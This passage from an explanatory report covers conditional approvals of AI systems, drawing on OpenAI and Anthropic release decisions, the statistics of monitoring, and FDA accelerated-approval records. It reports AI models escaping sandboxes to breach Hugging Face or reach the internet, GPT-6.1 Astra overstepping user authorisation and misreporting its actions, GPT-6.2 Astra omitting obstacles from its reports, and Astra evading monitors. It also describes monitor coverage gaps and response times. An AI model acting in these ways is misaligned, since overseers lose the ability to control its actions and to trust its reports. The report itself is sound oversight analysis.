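| Rollback trigger | Too many wrongful refunds in a week switch off refunds |

An agent limited to a tenth of the conversations makes about a tenth of the mistakes, but each one can cost just as much. Limiting the agent's tools makes some mistakes impossible. For example, an agent with no access to the payment system can't pay anyone, even if a customer persuades it to try.

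The duty to collect evidence is meant to check guesses that the reviewers had to make. The shop estimated its losses at up to $1,600 a month by assuming 200 manipulative conversations. Tests with simulated customers can't show how many such conversations really happen, so that assumption has to be checked against a month of real logs.

Conditions also differ in whether they still work if everyone forgets about them. The payment system will go on enforcing the $50 cap for years, but the weekly check ends the first time nobody does it, and the agent carries on as before. If an expiry date exists only in a document, the agent will still be issuing refunds on day 91. If the engineers make the agent's payment credentials expire on day 90, the refunds stop unless someone renews the approval.

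### Rewriting a vague condition

Suppose the shop's approver had written: "The team will monitor the agent for wrongful refunds and take appropriate action if problems arise." It would be almost impossible to break this condition. Nobody in particular has to read the logs, and staff can argue later about what counts as a problem. A more precise version might be:

> By noon each Monday, the payments analyst checks every refund that the agent approved alone in the previous week. If 15 or more broke shop policy, the on-call engineer sets the agent's refund limit to zero within an hour. The engineer does the same if the check is more than a day late. The limit stays at zero until the head of customer operations signs a new decision.

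This version has an owner, a measure, a deadline and a consequence. Without the rule about late checks, a busy team could avoid the trigger by not checking.

The trigger of 15 wrongful refunds a week is based on the shop's own estimate of at most 32 a month, or about 7.4 a week. At that rate, chance alone would produce 15 or more in only about one week in 100. If the trigger were instead anything above $400 a week, which is the accepted monthly loss divided by four and equals eight refunds of $50, chance alone would push the agent over it in nearly one week in three, and staff would soon start ignoring it. However, the higher trigger takes longer to detect a real problem. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach 15 in only about half of all weeks.

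### What can monitoring detect?

Suppose an assistant has 50,000 conversations a day, one in 100,000 of them causes a certain harm, and the monitor catches 60% of those cases. The company should expect

50,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.6 = 0.3

detections a day. If the harms occur independently, the chance of at least one detection in t days is

1 − e^(−0.3t)

The probability of at least one alert reaches 95% after ln(20)/0.3 days, or about ten days. A week without an alert would be weak evidence of safety, because it would happen 12% of the time even if harms were occurring at this rate.

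At this volume, ten days of use produces about 500,000 conversations. A staged release takes much longer to reach that number because it starts with a small share of users.

| Share of users | Conversations a day | Expected detections a day | Days for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.003 | About 1,000 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.03 | About 100 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 0.3 | About 10 |

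A two-week trial with 1% of users covers 7,000 conversations. That gives a 95% chance of detecting a harm that occurs once in about 1,400 conversations, so the trial is good for finding common faults but nearly useless for finding rare ones. Approvers should work out how many conversations each stage needs before deciding how many days it will last.

A slower release delays the harms, but if the monitor catches 60% of them, an average of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, will still happen by the time it catches one, whatever the size of the release. Even a perfect monitor can't prevent the first harm if it can only report. A company might accept that for a leaked phone number, but not for an attack on a hospital's computers that kills patients. For harms that severe, safeguards must be tested and running before release, and they must stop the harmful step instead of reporting it afterwards.

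A company can sometimes monitor for an earlier and more common event. If people make 100 serious attempts for every one that causes harm, the same monitor would detect an average of 30 a day and would probably catch the first within a few hours. The company would learn how often people try, but it would still need tests to find out how well its safeguards hold against the best attackers, who may be too few to appear in the early data.

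#### False alarms and missed cases

A monitor for rare harms can produce far more false alarms than real cases. If it checks about 50,000 harmless conversations a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff will get about 50 false alarms a day. In ten days, they would have to read about 500 false alarms to find three real cases. A condition that requires monitoring should therefore also require enough people to read the alerts.

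The 60% catch rate is also hard to know. If the monitor catches only 30%, ten quiet days are compatible with a harm rate of one in 50,000, twice the rate the company thought it had ruled out. The company could look for missed cases by reviewing a random sample of what the monitor let through. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screen for further review. In the example, the monitor misses 0.2 harms a day, so a 5% sample would contain one every 100 days on average, and the company would need about 300 days for a 95% chance of finding one. Random review works much better for common mistakes than for rare ones, so the company would do better to plant test cases to measure how well the monitor catches rare mistakes.

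### OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026

In August 2026, after one of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its own research. The new rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, they also cover all other work with tools.

Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity.

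A dangerous activity could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flags it, and activity that the system misses has no deadline. Most of the hour is spent on detection and human judgement. A central control can stop further output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November update.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, its expanded monitoring system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach. The article also reports that in September, a model in training reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three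 minutes later. The September case is better evidence because OpenAI built the system after the Hugging Face breach and knew what to look for in the replay.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference (running a model) that it monitors. If monitored inference used 30% of a company's computing power, the monitors would need another 6%, so *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the estimate by calling it "a fifth of the machine". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its compute it monitors and will not pass the cost on to customers.

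The main weakness before August was coverage. OpenAI had a good record with the systems it monitored. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that by March its monitor had analysed tens of millions of sessions with internal coding agents. About 1,000 led to moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none led to an alert at the highest level. But Constantin reports that monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. A condition that requires monitoring should therefore list the systems and interfaces it covers, including those that look harmless.

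### Claude Opus 4: safeguards before the need was certain

An approver can also require strong safeguards while the evidence is incomplete. In May 2025, Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter standard for preventing misuse and theft, before it had determined whether the model could give enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to need that standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents this as the company's first ASL-3 deployment.

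The safeguards included classifiers that read requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of weapons content. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One of them limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and a thief can copy only two gigabytes an hour. The theft would take about three weeks, which gives the security team time to notice. (Anthropic has not published the real figures.)

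Anthropic said it would keep testing the model and might remove or adjust the safeguards if it found the model was below the threshold. It set no deadline for this, but a delay would do little harm because the strict safeguards would stay on until then. If a company instead released a model with light safeguards and strengthened them once it had proof of danger, any delay in testing would be dangerous.

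### Claude Mythos: a limit on who may use the model

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly. Before giving staff wide access to an early version, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review, to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. Staff got access on February 24, 2026. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself, so in April Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

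The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Project Glasswing*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, notes that classifiers monitored the partners for misuse but didn't block their requests. Defenders often need to make the same requests as attackers, so blocking those requests would have prevented defensive work too. Without blocking, safety depended heavily on Anthropic's choice of partners and on how well those partners protected their accounts.

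Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the restriction. The company therefore couldn't use the policy to decide when to lift it.

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, who had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic wrote that general release would need "highly robust safeguards" against cyber misuse, which it had not yet developed. One week later, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class.

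Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards in place at launch. When classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also requires 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, so it can find attacks spread over many requests. Vetted partners could use Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

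The safeguards may have been nearly ready on June 2, with testing still under way. But outsiders can't tell whether they met the required standard or Anthropic relaxed it, because Anthropic attached no measure to "highly robust". Suppose Anthropic had announced in April that it would wait for 1,000 hours of outside attacks without a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request. Fable 5 would have passed, since a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced none. It would have failed if Anthropic had instead required that no outside tester make progress towards one, because the UK AI Security Institute made some in a brief initial test.

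Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models because of a US export-control directive, not a condition it had set for itself. It later restored access.

### GPT-6 Astra: a broad release with restricted functions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on September 3, 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and leadership then found the safeguards sufficient for a public launch.

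The conditions differed by user and by stage:

- Before internal use, Astra had to pass alignment evaluations that could block it. A period of restricted use followed before OpenAI made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent.
- For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI started with a small group of testers and planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. Individual members must turn on extra account security.
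- Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a version that refuses a broader range of cyber requests.
- When outside users run Astra with tools, a monitor checks its reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can pause or end the conversation.

The access limits make a large difference. In OpenAI's tests of whether Astra would build a working demonstration of a software flaw, it completed 2.4% of tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The condition's account security requirement is important because an attacker who stole a Daybreak Blue account would gain a lot.

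OpenAI couldn't rely on Astra's refusals alone, because they give limited protection against repeated attempts. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cyber prompts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. That estimate is pessimistic for the whole system, because the test left out OpenAI's other safeguards, such as classifiers that block answers and staff who ban accounts.

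The monitor for unauthorised actions also has gaps. It runs alongside the model's work, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and OpenAI warns that it may miss some misbehaviour. It doesn't cover one developer interface, on which Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, it can send an alert but can't pause the conversation automatically.

Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model includes less incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI treats monitoring as a second safeguard after the model's good behaviour, and Astra did better than Sol on most tests of that behaviour.

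None of the overview's seven main points about the launch includes an expiry date or a number of incidents that would make OpenAI withdraw the model. OpenAI's announced plans were mostly to relax the conditions, by reducing unnecessary interruptions and giving more defenders access. A fixed review date would have required someone to decide, using evidence from the first months, whether Astra should stay available on the same terms.

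### Is a conditional pass just a softened fail?

A sceptic could say that approvers use conditions to avoid the word "fail". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic released a public version of Mythos less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for the model. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first said that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. Both companies described their launch safeguards as stricter than they ultimately wanted. Withdrawing a model once customers depend on it is also harder than refusing to release it, so a company that releases a model under a weak condition may be unable to enforce any further ones.

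The main reply is that some evidence comes only from limited use. What OpenAI learned from using Astra internally shaped the monitor it launched for customers. Real traffic also shows how often a classifier interrupts legitimate work, which is easy to misjudge from invented prompts. The restricted release of Mythos also had large benefits, since partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in the programme's first weeks. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, relays Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare before more people had such a model.

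A limited release provides better evidence on some questions than on others. Vetted defenders can show whether a model is useful and how often its safeguards get in the way, but not how well those safeguards resist criminals. Defenders have little reason to attack the safeguards, and the Mythos classifiers weren't blocking their requests anyway. Anthropic had to get evidence of that resistance from paid attackers and outside testers, which it could have done without giving the partners access. An approver who justifies a limited release as a way to gather evidence should be able to say which question its users can help answer.

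A useful test of a conditional pass is whether the system would pass today with its restrictions in place. The refund agent would, because the shop can afford the losses under the $50 cap. If the approver had kept the $300 limit and given the engineers 60 days to make the agent harder to manipulate, customers would have been exploiting the original fault in the meantime. That conditional pass would have been a fail in practice, because its only condition would be a future repair.

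By this test, the April release of Mythos was a reasonable conditional pass because the limit on users was in force from the first day and addressed the danger Anthropic had found. Fable 5 and Astra also had their main safeguards in place at launch, but the case for them is weaker because it depends on how well those safeguards resist a public that includes determined attackers. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, which shows that it doesn't treat a conditional release as automatic. For a model that could cause a disaster in a single use, the approver needs convincing evidence before launch that the blocking safeguards work. Without that evidence, the model should fail, even if the company has an excellent monitoring plan.

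## Are the conditions kept after approval?

Where anyone has checked, organisations often meet their conditions late, and sometimes nobody enforces them. The best records come from US drug regulation, which lets companies sell some medicines before showing that patients benefit. Auditors have also examined US government computer systems that run with known security flaws. Almost no comparable records exist for AI.

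### Drugs on sale before the final trial

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can start selling a drug once trials show an effect on a surrogate measure, which researchers can observe sooner than the benefit patients hope for. For a cancer drug, the surrogate is usually tumour shrinkage. In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial by an agreed deadline. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it doesn't, the company can withdraw the drug for that use, or the FDA can revoke the approval.

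Drug companies miss about half of their deadlines for confirmatory trials after accelerated approval. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined 100 trials that were complete or due by September 2021, and 54 were late. Companies had finished 27 of the late trials, typically a year after the deadline, and had withdrawn the drug's approved use in three other cases. The remaining 24 trials were still unfinished, a median of 1.8 years overdue.

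*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, gives a lower figure. Of the 104 approvals with unfinished trials, 35 (34%) had a trial past its planned completion date. That count leaves out trials that finished late and includes trials that weren't due yet, so it is a poor guide to how often companies miss deadlines. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials.

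When the FDA approves a cancer drug early for a particular use, it usually grants regular approval later. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed 166 of these early approvals, granted between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% to regular approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 18%, and the rest were still pending.

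Regular approval doesn't always mean that a trial found a benefit, however. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a study of 46 uses for which drugmakers had had at least five years to run the trials. By the researchers' standard, 43% (20 uses) had shown a clinical benefit, but the FDA had converted 63% (29 uses) to regular approval, so at least nine were converted without a demonstrated benefit. The FDA based some conversions on tumour shrinkage, the same sort of evidence that had justified early sale.

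#### How long do unconfirmed drugs stay on sale?

Whether the conditions are kept depends partly on when the confirmatory trial starts. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) found that cancer drug uses that were later withdrawn stayed on the market for a median of 3.8 years if a confirmatory trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years if not. Nine of the 31 withdrawals were for lack of confirmatory data.

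The AACR article reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. Some of that improvement is probably due to shorter follow-up. Drugs approved in 2017 had been approved for less than 9.9 years at the time of the study, so it could not yet include slow withdrawals among the newer drugs.

Even when a trial fails, approval doesn't end automatically. Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021), in *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials*, found 18 cancer uses whose trials had failed or never finished. By July 2021 the makers had withdrawn 11, the FDA had revoked one over the maker's objection, and six remained on the label. The median time from the announcement of bad results to withdrawal was 1.6 years.

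The record outside cancer looks worse, though the numbers are small. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* identifies eight drug uses with a failed trial. Only one was withdrawn for that reason, more than 11 years after approval. Three of the others received regular approval after different trials succeeded, so a single failed trial isn't always a good reason to withdraw a drug.

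Early access can still be worthwhile when trials run late. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that 178,708 Medicare patients got cancer drugs early and gained a total of 76,164 years of life, about five months each on average. But three approvals produced 68% of the gain, and 17% of the patients received drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. Faster trials would have spared some of those patients that treatment without denying anyone the drugs that worked.

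#### What the 2022 reform changed

Before December 2022, the FDA's regulations said that confirmatory trials should be under way at approval. But the agency couldn't refuse a drug on the grounds that its trial hadn't started, said an FDA official quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Congress then gave the FDA that power. The USC Schaeffer Center (2025) notes that the reform also requires the agency to set study conditions before approval and speeds up withdrawal. Companies must report progress every six months.

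Starting the trial earlier probably helps. Among the cancer drugs that won regular approval, Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the trial was already running at accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't. But starting a trial doesn't guarantee it will be finished. RAPS reports that the FDA acknowledges in draft guidance that some trials have stalled.

According to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?*, 10 of the 11 new products that received accelerated approval in 2023 had trials under way or complete. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because about 75% of the older cancer approvals with a final outcome had met the same standard. At that rate, at least 10 out of 11 would meet it by chance about one year in five. It is also too early to tell whether the trials will finish late. The FDA has typically allowed about 3.5 years, so many trials for the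 2023 products would be due only in 2026 or 2027.

### Government computers with known flaws

US government agencies give conditional approvals to their own software. Before a system goes live, an official grants an authorisation to operate, and can attach conditions if security tests find flaws. A "plan of action and milestones" then lists each flaw and the deadline for fixing it.

The US Postal Service can grant an application full authorisation, grant it conditional authorisation or deny it. USPS OIG's *Mitigation of Findings Identified During Assessment and Authorization Process* (2022) reports on a sample of 115 applications. Auditors found that some were still running under conditional authorisation with serious flaws that managers had known about since as early as October 2020. Under the service's rules, an application that misses its repair date should move to denial, but the security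 office wasn't enforcing this, and the auditors wrote that unaddressed findings had "no consequences".

In one case the Postal Service had known about a security gap since at least 2011 and missed the deadline for fixing it. After suspicious logins, it had to notify people of a possible data breach and force password resets. The public version of the audit blacks out the number of applications with overdue repairs, so outsiders can't tell how common the problem was. Managers agreed to have a committee of executives review overdue cases, and USPS OIG now lists its recommendation as closed.

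Audits of other agencies found problems earlier in the process. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, gave its main network a one-year provisional authorisation in September 2016. FCW's *OPM's IT authorization process a 'material weakness,' IG says* (2017) reports that OPM didn't enter the weaknesses found during the authorisation review in its plan of action, so the plan had no dates for repairing them. OPM objected that the auditors hadn't seen all of its documents. For the 2016 fiscal year, auditors found overdue plans and milestones for most of OPM's systems, according to ExecutiveGov.

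Authorisations can also expire without being renewed. MeriTalk reports an audit of a State Department technology office in which four of six systems had expired authorisations. According to GovConWire's *2 years after massive data breach OPM still has IT vulnerabilities* (2017), OPM auditors acknowledged that an expired authorisation doesn't prove a system is unsafe, but said such a system is much more likely to contain undiscovered flaws.

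These audits show that conditional authorisations can continue long after their terms have lapsed. They don't give a failure rate for the whole government, because they cover a few agencies, several of the audits are years old, and inspectors tend to look where they expect trouble.

### What is known about AI

The broadest study of AI companies' promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%.

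The researchers could score only what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security but no public account of it would score poorly, which may explain part of the 17%. The commitments were also general promises, so a company could score well and still stop meeting a monitoring condition on a particular model.

Companies can also avoid breaking a commitment by weakening it first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. Anthropic got the best grade in the institute's assessment, a C+. A study that checks companies only against their current policies would miss such changes.

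The Midas Project, a campaign group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety commitments and violations of them. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model, and lists OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 under "Evading the rules". A list of alleged violations can't give a compliance rate, because it doesn't count the commitments that companies kept.

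#### Anthropic's duty to report deviations

Anthropic has a more specific rule for the safeguards described in its Risk Reports. It must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy deviations, usually in the next Risk Report. It must also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

Anthropic's policy lets the company deviate from the safeguards a report describes if it discloses the deviation. Suppose a report describes a classifier that checks every request, and engineers switch it off for two weeks to fix a fault. Anthropic can comply by disclosing the gap afterwards. If the gap begins just after one report, the public might not hear of it for six months. Some flexibility is sensible, since a company shouldn't have to keep a broken classifier running to match an old description, but it means the policy can't guarantee that the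 safeguards behind an approval stay in place.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Reviewers could check, for example, whether executives sent a report to the board. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review, so reviewers don't have to judge whether the safeguards worked. It also doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the findings. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on those reports.

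#### Missing data

No frontier developer appears to publish a list of its release conditions with a record of which ones it kept, missed or dropped. Outsiders can't tell, for instance, whether every member of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme has turned on the required account security. OpenAI could publish the percentage of members with it turned on, which wouldn't help an attacker much.

Similarly, no public audit appears to have measured how many high-impact AI systems at US agencies met the required practices by the April 2026 deadline, or how many still do. Auditors could start with an agency's inventory of AI systems, but to check the conditions they would also need the terms of each approval and evidence from after launch. For example, a complete inventory could list a benefits tool correctly even if the appeal route that justified its approval had stopped working.

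### Why conditions lapse

People come to depend on a system once it is in use. After 90 days with a refund agent, the furniture shop may have moved its refund staff to other jobs, so switching the agent off would leave customers waiting, even if the agent had failed its weekly checks. Patients and doctors can similarly come to depend on a drug, and Gyawali and colleagues found that treatment guidelines sometimes kept recommending drugs for uses that the FDA or the maker had already withdrawn.

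However, dependence may be weaker than it looks. Craven (2025) reports in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* that use of the drugs studied fell after negative trial results, even though they remained on sale for other diseases. Many doctors evidently prescribed the drugs less once they had clear evidence. The long delays came from producing that evidence and formally acting on it.

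The person or company responsible for a condition may also change. BioPharma Dive lists changes in drug ownership and in the standard treatment among the main causes of late trials. At the furniture shop, the Monday refund check could end because the payments analyst takes another job and the replacement never hears about it. Information can also be lost when one organisation relies on another's approval. MeriTalk reports that US military officials authorised the use of cloud services without reviewing all the required documents, so they may not have known about the remaining risks.

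I think the most important reason is that a system usually keeps running unless someone makes a new decision to stop it. The Postal Service had a rule for moving overdue applications to denial, but somebody still had to apply it. A scheduled review can force the decision. In April 2021 an FDA advisory committee publicly considered six uses of cancer drugs whose trials had failed. It voted against keeping two, and the makers withdrew both that July. It voted to keep the other four until further trials finished.

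Organisations also have less reason to hurry when they expect bad news. Tibau and colleagues found that cancer drugs with a high benefit in their confirmatory trials reached regular approval in a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the others. Large benefits are easier to detect, so this difference doesn't prove that companies stall. But an approver shouldn't assume that overdue evidence will be favourable.

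### How far do these records apply to AI?

The drug figures can't be used to estimate how often AI companies will break their conditions, because AI companies should find conditions easier to keep. A cancer trial can take years because researchers have to wait to see how long patients live, while an AI developer with 50,000 conversations a day can answer some questions in two weeks. A developer that hosts its own model can also switch it off, whereas a drug has to be recalled from pharmacies.

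It is harder for outsiders to check whether a frontier AI developer has kept its conditions than whether a drug company has. The FDA sets deadlines for companies it doesn't own, and researchers can compare those deadlines with public trial records. A frontier developer usually writes its own conditions, decides whether it has met them and chooses what to publish. AI is closer to government computer systems, where the agency that needs the software also approves it. But those agencies have inspectors general, who can demand internal records and publish at least part of what they find.

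AI models also change much faster than drugs. Replacing a model can solve a problem if the new one lacks the old one's fault, but it can also restart the deadline for meeting a condition. Suppose the furniture shop must count manipulative customers within 90 days of each approval, but its supplier replaces the model every 60 days and each new version needs a new approval. The shop could run the agent for years without ever reaching the deadline for the count.

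The shop can avoid this by attaching the deadline to the job of handling refunds, so it carries over to each new model. If the supplier changes the model 60 days into the count, the shop has 30 days left to finish it. Evidence about the old model's mistakes may no longer apply, but the number of customers who try to cheat probably won't change much with the software. Conditions on an old model should also last until the shop stops using it, because some tools may still call it after a new version is released.

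## What happens when a system fails?

When a system fails, the organisation can repair and retest it, propose a narrower use, keep it for its own staff, train a successor or cancel it. The best choice depends mostly on why the system failed. Engineers can improve a weak safeguard without changing the model, but if the problem is the model's own behaviour, they may have to retrain it.

### Five options for the refund agent

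If the furniture shop's approver had failed the refund agent outright, the work needed before the next review would have depended on which option the shop chose.

| Option | What the shop might do | What the next review needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and retest | Make the agent check whether staff really promised a refund | An explanation of the fault, new tests for it and a repeat of the old tests |
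| Narrow the use | Let the agent look up orders but not issue refunds | A new description of the use, and evidence that the agent can't pay anyone |
| Keep it internal | Let staff use it to draft replies | A separate review of the harm it could do with staff access |
| Train a successor | Build a new agent on a newer model | A full review that includes the tests the old agent failed |
| Cancel | Return all refunds to staff | Nothing, unless someone revives the project |

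A repaired agent has to repeat the old tests because a repair can break something else. An agent that has learned to distrust customers might refuse refunds they are owed. That fault would appear in the 900 ordinary conversations, which the engineers might be tempted to skip because the agent did well on them the first time.

Narrowing the agent's use is often the quickest remedy, since the shop can remove its access to payments without understanding why customers can fool it. The reviewer then needs evidence that the limit works, for example from engineers who tried to make the agent pay someone and couldn't.

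If the project is cancelled, the engineers should revoke the agent's payment credentials, because a forgotten test version could otherwise go on issuing refunds. They should also keep the test results, so that a team that revives the idea later knows what went wrong.

Sometimes reviewers hold a system back because they don't know enough about it. The delay is useful only if someone uses it to gather evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure of the model's safety properties.

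### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, had been on sale for 25 days.

In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it continued tasks without asking for permission and relied on external tools when that was unsafe. It was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Both articles draw on a *Wall Street Journal* report that quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

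The two faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks the model to correct a spreadsheet, and the model emails a supplier for missing figures without permission. If it reports the email, the user can apologise to the supplier and tighten the instructions, but if it reports only the correction, the user has no reason to look for a problem.

GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what Jain called "laziness", or taking shortcuts instead of being thorough. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. A model that finds a folder locked can give up too early, or it can look for another way in when it should have asked. Training that rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks might therefore both reduce laziness and increase overstepping, though OpenAI has not confirmed that this happened here.

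OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting (Jain, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI was investigating several security incidents at the time, but Mint reports that Astra was not the model that had reached the internet during training on September 20. The company therefore seems to have shelved Astra because of its test results.

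OpenAI planned to keep the base model and put it through more reinforcement learning to produce later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The company also planned in-depth studies of what had caused the problems, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). OpenAI still sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model in the same series.

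#### What did GPT-6.2 Astra fix?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after shelving its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a model for complex professional work that follows users' directions more closely when it makes slides, documents and spreadsheets. This product improvement doesn't show whether the model stays within its authority.

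The system card has better evidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes its main findings, which compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests, particularly those that measure work as an agent, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work.

Overstepping therefore looks fixed, in that the new model is probably about as good as the one already on sale, but honest reporting looks only partly fixed. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than giving a false account of an action, but it could still mislead a user into thinking a job went smoothly. Because these findings don't compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much the extra training achieved.

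OpenAI doesn't automatically fail a model for doing worse than its predecessor. It released the GPT-5.6 models even though it reported in their system card that they had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. According to OpenAI's safety overview, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse than GPT-6 Astra but still better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had sold a few months earlier. That would mean OpenAI had raised its standard. Alternatively, GPT-6.1 Astra may have overstepped more than any model the company had released.

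The company could settle this by publishing the failure rates for all four models, but it doesn't appear to have done so. It also doesn't appear to have said what score would have passed, what caused the faults, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra uses the base model it kept.

### Anthropic's three delays

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for the AI industry to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. The essay also announced three delays at Anthropic:

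- The company paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It gave no end date.
- It delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited the model's use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls.
- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

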